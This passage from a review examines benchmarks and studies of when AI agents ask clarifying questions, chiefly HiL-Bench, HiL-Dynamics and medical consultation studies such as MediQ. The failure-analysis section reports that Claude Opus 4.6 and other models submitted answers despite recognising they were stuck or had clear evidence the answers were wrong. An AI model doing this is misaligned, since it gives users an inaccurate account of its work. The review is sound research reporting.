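Vaughan also reports that the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when it may already have committed to a wrong approach. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) covers gaps that become visible only after work has begun. With Kimi K2.6, the pair fixed the same 69.4% of issues but asked questions about 87% of them, averaging 8.7 questions.

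A few tests from 2026 did vary the instruction itself. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), one prompt had the agent, before talking to the user, identify the type of issue and list the details needed to resolve it. Agents with this prompt had the highest average success rate, above the 44.1% of a plain interactive agent, and the lowest average cost. This suggests that an instruction works better when it gives the model a way to find gaps, not just permission to ask about them. The Decoder reports that for agents that search the web, a system prompt telling them to watch for ambiguity and ask when in doubt was not enough.

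*CONTRA* (2026) bases the decision on how programs behave rather than on the model's own judgement. The system proposes questions, writes and runs programs based on different possible answers, and favours questions whose answers would change what the program does. This applies the rule that a question is useless if every answer leads to the same action.

In tests with GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, this method balanced precision and recall better than prompting the model to decide for itself, which often missed necessary questions. But the tasks involved single functions, which a model can write several times with little computation. Building several versions of a whole project to choose one question would take much more.

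## HiL-Bench: knowledge that only a colleague can supply

Coding agents can fix many shortened issues without asking questions because the code reveals some of the missing information. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to prevent this. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released it in April 2026. The missing facts are in no file the agent can open, so it has to get them from a person.

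### One missing definition

One task requires a count of "quick pit stops" in a database, but no document defines "quick". (A pit stop is a car's pause for service during a race.) The agent can find the table of stops and the column with their durations, and can write nearly the whole query. In simplified form, it is

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM pit_stops WHERE seconds < ?`

and only the number at the end is missing. Suppose 40 stops took under 20 seconds, 300 took under 23 and 900 took under 25. Each cut-off produces a query that runs without an error and returns a plausible total, so a wrong guess looks just like a right one.

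Knowing about motor racing doesn't help the agent find the cut-off for a "quick" stop, because the cut-off is whatever the person who wants the count has in mind. Adding "Consider what is not stated" to the prompt might get the agent to notice that "quick" needs a definition, but the prompt can't supply the number. The agent can get it in one turn by asking, "Below how many seconds does a stop count as quick?"

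### 300 tasks with gaps that cannot be guessed

Half of the 300 tasks are software changes taken from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% are missing values like the pit-stop cut-off, and 36% are ambiguous terms such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

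The annotators were not allowed to hide anything that the agent could look up or that an experienced programmer would guess. For instance, they could not hide that a program should retry a failed connection three times, because three is too common a default. After five or six rounds of human review, each task also had to pass two automatic checks. The first required that a set of reference models solve the task no more than 5% of the time without the hidden information, and the second that at least one model solve it about 90% of the time when given all of that information.

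Part of the main result follows directly from the first check. The researchers removed tasks that an agent could complete without asking, so an agent that never asks will fail nearly every task. The scores therefore don't show how often agents run into gaps they must ask about in ordinary work, where many missing details have a sensible default.

The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". In a comparison with human judgements, 97% of the questions the tool accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

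Each question can close only one gap, and the tool rejects broad questions. A real colleague would be easier to deal with. Most people would define both "quick" and "experienced" if asked about them together, and would respond to a vague question by asking what the agent wanted to know.

### Ask-F1

Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

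P is precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. R is recall, the share of the gaps that those questions resolve. In the paper's example, a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / (0.80 + 0.08) = 0.128 / 0.88 = 14.5%.

The ordinary average of 80% and 8% is 44%, but Ask-F1 stays close to the lower number. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with only ten questions, its precision would have been 40% and its Ask-F1 53.3%.

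An agent that hardly asks can also score too well under this formula. If it asks one good question about a task with five gaps, it gets a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33.3%, more than twice the score of the agent with 50 questions. Both agents would fail the task, because a correct solution requires all five answers, so the researchers also report how many tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

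Every task in HiL-Bench is missing information, so neither measure covers complete requests. The benchmark can show that an agent asked the wrong questions, but not whether it would ask unnecessary ones when the request already included everything it needed.

### Results for four models

The researchers gave four models the tasks with all the answers included, and again with the answers removed and ask_human available.

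| Model | Solved, full information | Solved, with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
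| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary by the same team, gives slightly different figures, including 12% for the best model on software tasks.

The drop occurs partly because the chances of resolving each gap multiply, so an agent can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks, which have four gaps on average. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it achieved.

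The same calculation predicts that GPT-5.4 would solve fewer than 1% of the database tasks, but it solved 17.3%. It probably asked about everything in some tasks and about little or nothing in the rest.

All four models did much worse on software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that the models know so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, while an undefined business term in a database is easier to notice. This is plausible, though they didn't test it.

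### Guessing, carrying on and asking too broadly

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 classify how the agents failed in more than 3,600 records of failed attempts. The GPT models mostly guessed without noticing a gap. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 questions per task and GPT-5.3 Codex asked 1.0, too few to resolve four gaps, since each question resolves at most one. In one task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge. In another, the business notes stated that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the database, but the model wrote a query that used it.

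Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and carried on. The researchers report that it recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from nine of 20 failures on database tasks, in attempts where the agent had no ask_human tool. With the tool, eight of 20 failures were in the same category (submitting an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong), compared with 12 failures for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 does seem to differ in one way, since it was the only model the researchers saw write that a task was infeasible.

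Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% targeted missing information. The tool rejected many of the questions because they were too broad. Broad questions hurt the model more here than they would with a person, who could answer them in part.

Elfeki and colleagues argue that each model family has its own pattern of failure, which holds across both kinds of task. The figures on questions fit this claim poorly. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 was the model that asked too broadly. It asked 4.7 questions per task, only 26% of which were about missing information, while Gemini asked 2.7, nearly half of which were.

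An elicitation prompt that encourages questions might help a model that asks one per task, but a model that already asks six or seven needs to ask more specific ones.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

The researchers also tested how many gaps Opus 4.6 could find before starting work. It had the text of the database tasks and the ask_human tool, but could not inspect the database, run queries or read the business notes. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it could explore. Each task had about four gaps, so it found fewer than one for every two tasks. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the text.

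This limits how well the instruction "ask me all your questions before you start" can work. In one task, the database has seven similarly labeled rating columns, and nothing shows which one holds the "overall" rating. An agent can't ask about those columns until it has seen them.

The pit-stop question is different, because "quick" is obviously vague. But an agent that has only read the request doesn't know whether the business notes define the word. It has to read the notes to know that the question is necessary, and asking sooner may take up a colleague's time with something it could have looked up.

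The test used one model and only database tasks. The researchers also didn't tell the agent to list every possible doubt, and doing so might have raised the 11%. Even so, someone who wants useful questions from an agent should probably tell it to read the available material first and to ask whenever it reaches something it can't resolve, even halfway through the work.

### What the agents were told about asking

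The agents in the benchmark already had an instruction much like that. According to Scale's results page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human collaborator is available through ask_human and instructs it to use the tool for information it can't resolve from its environment. The low scores from April therefore came from agents with a sensible elicitation prompt. The researchers did not vary the prompt's wording, so the original study does not test prompting directly.

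*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers a month later, did vary the instructions. It ran the tasks in coding products, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Both products have a built-in way to ask the user a question, but with their default settings the agents rarely used it. Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code solved 3%.

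The researchers then added a guide on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt, and gave the agents the ask_human tool alongside the built-in one. With the best version for each product, Codex rose to 53% but Claude Code to only 15%.

Two of the changes affected the two products differently. The basic version of the guide let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. A stricter version removed this exception with the rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". This raised Claude Code's success rate by 22%, apparently in relative terms, but had no effect on Codex's.

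The researchers also added a demand to the stricter rule, with phrases such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". With this version, Codex reached its 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions than before and solved 12% of the tasks. As with the three strengths of encouragement in *Ambig-SWE*, the best wording for one system worked poorly for another.

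The rise from 7% to 53% should not be credited to wording alone, because Codex also received a new tool. Trinh and colleagues note that some products discourage or even prevent questions once the agent has begun to write code, so part of the gain may come from having a working way to ask at that stage. As a rough comparison, the same model, GPT-5.5, solved 29% of the tasks in the original benchmark's plainer software, where ask_human was available from the start. Its score therefore varied with the software and instructions around it.

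Every request in the follow-up test was incomplete, so the demand to ask was always correct. An agent given the same demand might ask just as often when a request is complete, but the test could not show this. Even the best versions stayed well below what the agents achieved with full information.

### Training a model to seek help

Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to ask better questions. Each of the two fields had 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

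Suppose a task has four gaps, and the model finds three of them with five questions. It earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. If it needed 23 questions to find the same three, it would earn 0.9 − 2.0 + 0.75 = −0.35.

The reward still encourages questions that are unlikely to succeed. In a task with four gaps, a successful question earns 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, while a failed one loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of success, though most people would want a colleague to be surer than that before interrupting them.

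| Tasks used for training and testing | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The model was not rewarded for solving the task, so it seems to have solved more tasks because it had more of the answers. But each field had 30 test tasks, so the gain on software is about two tasks, which could be due to chance.

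Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though less than training on the same kind of task did. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than rules about databases or code. But the model may instead have learned that there is always something to ask about, which is simpler and useful on every task in this benchmark.

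The training could not have taught the Qwen model to refrain from asking when nothing is missing, because every training task had gaps and the model received no reward at the end unless it found at least one. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on incomplete maths problems, it also asked questions about every complete one. Nobody has reported how the trained Qwen model behaves on complete tasks, so it is hard to tell whether its judgement improved or it just became more willing to ask.

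### Scores since April 2026

Newer models do far better. The table compares the share of tasks solved across both fields, taken from the paper's longer list of models, with the scores on the results page as of 5 December 2026. The page doesn't label its scores, but they are consistent with the same measure.

| Model | Score in the paper | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | | 79.7 |
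| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.7 |

The leading models' scores are uncertain by four to five points either way, so the top three are effectively tied. Several older models score much higher in December than in the paper, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* gives no reason. The tasks, the software or the instructions may have changed. Comparing scores within the December column is safer. The best score there is about twice that of Opus 4.6, which was the best of the four models in the original main test.

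With full information, Opus 4.6 averaged about 80% across the two fields. Muse Wonder now does as well, even though it has to notice what information is missing and ask for it. The claim that agents can't tell when to ask for help was fair in April but no longer holds for the strongest models on this test. But GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3, no better than their predecessors.

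It isn't clear what produced the improvement. Meta, which developed the leading model, writes in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that the model "asks for clarification when needed" but doesn't explain how it trained the model to do so. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could train on them or on similar ones, and the overall score combines these with the 100 tasks that Scale keeps private. It also doesn't show how many needless questions an agent asked before reaching a correct solution.

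## Medical questions: asking patients for missing facts

To answer a question about someone's symptoms, a model needs general medical knowledge. Large models have stored much of this knowledge, though they sometimes fail to recall it. The model also needs facts about that person, such as when the pain began and which drugs they take. It can't know these facts unless someone provides them, just as it can't know what counts as a "quick" pit stop without being told. Patients are harder to question than colleagues because they often don't know which details matter.

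### MediQ's simulated consultations

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions and 140 dermatology cases into conversations. A model called the Expert system plays the doctor and starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A simulated patient, the Patient system, has the rest of the record. In one case, the Expert system is told that a 40-year-old woman has difficulty falling asleep, little appetite and constant tiredness, and it must choose one of four drugs. The full record adds that she feels hopeless, can't concentrate and has lost weight, which suggests depression and not just poor sleep.

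When GPT-3.5 played the patient and simply answered from the record, the record supported only 56% of its statements. Li and colleagues raised that share to 89% by splitting the record into single facts and having the model reply with the relevant ones.

When the models had no option to ask questions, they always answered. The researchers then told them to either ask a question or choose an answer at each turn. The table shows the accuracy of two of the four models under this prompt and under a more elaborate method that first checks the model's confidence.

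| Model and cases | Opening details only | Told to ask or answer | With a separate confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, exam questions | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5, dermatology | 53.6% | 45.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, dermatology | 60.7% | 62.1% | 72.1% |

Across all the models and both sets of cases, the simple prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to about 44%. This is the best-known result from MediQ, but GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did better with the prompt on both sets, and Llama 3 70B did slightly better on dermatology. The standard errors are about 1.4 points for exam questions and 4 points for dermatology, so several of the individual changes could be due to chance.

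In most cases, no model asked any questions. A model that asks nothing has the same facts as before, so the loss must come either from the conversations with questions or from the change of prompt.

### Deciding separately whether to answer

The more elaborate method has a design similar to CLAM's. A separate prompt has the model rate on a five-point scale how confident it is that it can answer, and give its reasons. The model does this three times, and the system averages the ratings. If the average is too low, another prompt has the model write a question for the patient.

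Li and colleagues report that this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on exam questions by 22.3% over the simple prompt, again in relative terms, though the figures in the table give 19%. With the complete record, GPT-3.5 scored 55.8%, so the method recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when details were missing. The researchers tried several confidence thresholds and reported the best, which may overstate the gain somewhat.

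Having the model write out its reasons mattered more than the kind of rating. Writing them out improved its questions more than its decisions about when to ask. In one conversation, the model noted that the patient had listed current medications but hadn't mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

Li and colleagues also set the number of questions in advance, regardless of the case. Accuracy rose with more questions at first, but fell when there were too many. An instruction such as "ask me ten questions first" could lower accuracy in the same way.

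### Facts the model obtained but did not use

To find out why the simple prompt had failed, the researchers edited GPT-3.5's conversations before it gave its final answer. Some of its questions repeated earlier ones, and others were about information the record didn't contain. Deleting the repeated questions and rewriting the rest of the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, to 2.3 points above the score with the opening details alone.

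The edits added no facts about the patient, so GPT-3.5 had obtained useful answers but failed to use them when they were scattered through a dialogue. A user can try the same remedy by copying the facts from a long exchange into one paragraph and starting a new conversation with it.

Newer models probably handle dialogue better, but they still differ in how well they use answers. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same finished transcript of a guessing game, and the stronger models identified the hidden object more reliably.

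Huang and colleagues also criticise MediQ for judging questions by final accuracy. A model with 30 billion weights answered about 60–70% of MediQ's cases correctly from the opening details alone, so a good score may mostly reflect good guessing about typical patients.

### People using a chatbot to assess symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated patient with real people. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and registered their design and main analysis in advance. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others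 had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

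The 94.9% figure describes a model that reads a complete case and answers, while the 34.5% figure describes what a person wrote down after a conversation with a model. The gap between them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of symptoms that users left out or that the models failed to ask about. It can also reflect how the model replied and what the person decided to believe. The conversations themselves give an intermediate figure.

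| Model | Names a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before any relevant condition came up. At least 34 more were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had mentioned it. Better questions from the model could directly reduce only the earlier loss, which also includes cases where the model misread what the user had written.

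The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant, which partly excuses participants for leaving out good suggestions. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than they would have done by choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

### What the transcripts showed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

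In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario meant bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, though the messages were otherwise very similar and Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. A sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed, so GPT-4o would have done well to ask the first person about it. Even without the answer, the other symptoms were serious enough that the advice to lie down was a bad mistake.

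Some of the problems came from how people used the models. Several people asked mainly narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms. One apparently withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions later. Two seem to have trusted the model because it came across as human, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The experiment didn't test a model instructed to ask about symptoms, so it can't show how much such an instruction would help. It also ran between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they consider it unclear whether people using them would do better.

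Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people in this kind of experiment. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and it did well in different scenarios. These differences are a reason for caution about every result in this section that comes from a simulated patient or a stored record, including MediQ's.

### Instructions to ask about a patient

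OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on realistic health conversations and grades their responses against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. One of its seven themes is context-seeking. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes this as noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most informative details.

*InclusionMed* (2026) reports results for ten current models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a related test, HealthBench Professional. "Information gathering and clarification" was the weakest of eight categories, with a median of 66.1% of the weighted criteria met. It ranked last for seven of the ten models. The best category, adapting to the patient's context and resources, reached 79.7%. Even so, these models did much better at gathering information than the models in MediQ that hardly ever asked questions. But the criteria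 apply to the model's reply, so the scores don't measure whether its questions would have led to a better diagnosis.

An elicitation prompt can raise scores on this test. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from researchers developing a medical model, tested four models with a prompt that told them to identify missing information that could change the answer and to "ask focused questions when needed". All four scored higher with the prompt than without it, even after adjusting for answer length. The report gives no figures for the gains. The prompt also told the models to state their assumptions, invent no facts about the patient and check the request for false premises, so the questions may account for only part of the improvement.

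Google researchers tested different instructions for their assistant on real users in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. One version answered a question about symptoms at once and then asked for details. Another had a system prompt that required four to ten clarifying questions before any answer. Eight of the ten participants preferred to wait for the answer. People with a health worry may therefore tolerate more questions than people looking for a restaurant.

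The same researchers later trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to seek context and compared it with the ordinary model. The first reply contained no question in 90.1% of conversations with the ordinary model and 4.2% with the trained version. The 130 participants found the trained version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The trained version also displayed its questions and answers in separate columns, which may partly explain its higher ratings. The study measured satisfaction but not whether the advice was correct. That is a serious gap given Bean and colleagues' results, because people can find a conversation helpful and still misunderstand what is wrong with them.

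### Asking for the wrong facts

A model may ask many questions and still miss the important ones. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured this on 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record, so failures are unlikely to come from a lack of medical knowledge.

In one condition, the model saw only the opening details and requested one fact at a time. In the other, it read the whole record except the diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the facts obtained so far. After three requests, the diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% when the session was given the three highest-ranked facts. After 12 requests, it was right in 52.5% of cases, compared with 77.3% with the 12 highest-ranked facts.

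Wasted requests explain part of the gap. A quarter were for facts the model already had, and 16% matched nothing in the record, so three requests produced only about two new facts. But when Ling gave the model equally few facts in the other condition, it was still right in 63.0% of cases. Having the model choose requests from a menu instead of writing them freely didn't help either. In 65% of cases, the model failed to request the most useful fact within six attempts.

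Ling also took cases with a wrong diagnosis and added one missing fact. Adding the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same record. The model could therefore use the important fact when it was provided. It handled less important facts worse, and new information sometimes moved its estimates away from the right diagnosis.

The comparison is harsh, because it is much easier to pick out the useful facts after seeing them. A doctor can't know in advance which of ten tests will come back abnormal, and Ling accepts that no real questioner could close the whole gap. Some of the gap seems avoidable, though. On 200 other cases, a more structured way of choosing questions raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 points over free questioning. It is also unclear which model the main figures describe. Ling names GPT-5.5 in the main text,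 but the appendix lists DeepSeek V3.2 instead, with GPT-5.5 used only to mark the answers.

The order of questions matters too. Huang and colleagues built part of their test from the decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. For pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic, so a model should find that out first. When models asked questions in the wrong order, their final answers were less accurate, even if they eventually got every fact they needed.

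Huang and colleagues then put the guidelines' decision trees into the prompt word for word. Accuracy rose substantially, but the models still sometimes failed to follow the right path, even though they had both the medical rules and a way to get the patient's facts. Across all the subjects in the test, which also include mathematics and logic, models usually noticed that something was missing but often stopped asking too soon.

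### When newer models choose to ask

Training a model on medicine doesn't by itself make it ask for missing facts. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on sorting reports of incidents that put patients at risk, and includes 1,362 cases that lack a necessary fact. The top-performing Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked roughly one question per case. Three models specialised in medicine almost never asked any. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts.

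Those figures cover only incomplete cases. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) took 50 artificial patient records and showed models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each one. The models weren't told how much of the record was hidden. They could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a doctor.

| Model | Still asked with the whole record visible |
|---|---|
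| Qwen 3.8 27B | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% |

Qwen asked in 80% of cases when it saw only a quarter of the record, so its asking depended only weakly on what was missing. As on VagueBench, some of its questions about complete records may have been reasonable. Gemini and GPT rarely over-asked. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases even with a quarter of the record hidden, while GPT was more inclined to hand cases to a doctor. Given the same instructions, at least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations.

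Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. For each of 105 situations in which it asked for a fact, they compared that fact with one drawn at random from the hidden part of the record. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 67.6% of the time with its chosen fact and 57.1% with the random one, a difference that Yang and Wu consider inconclusive. The effect on whether the diagnosis was correct was even less clear. Asking may have made Qwen more willing to make a diagnosis without making it correct more often.
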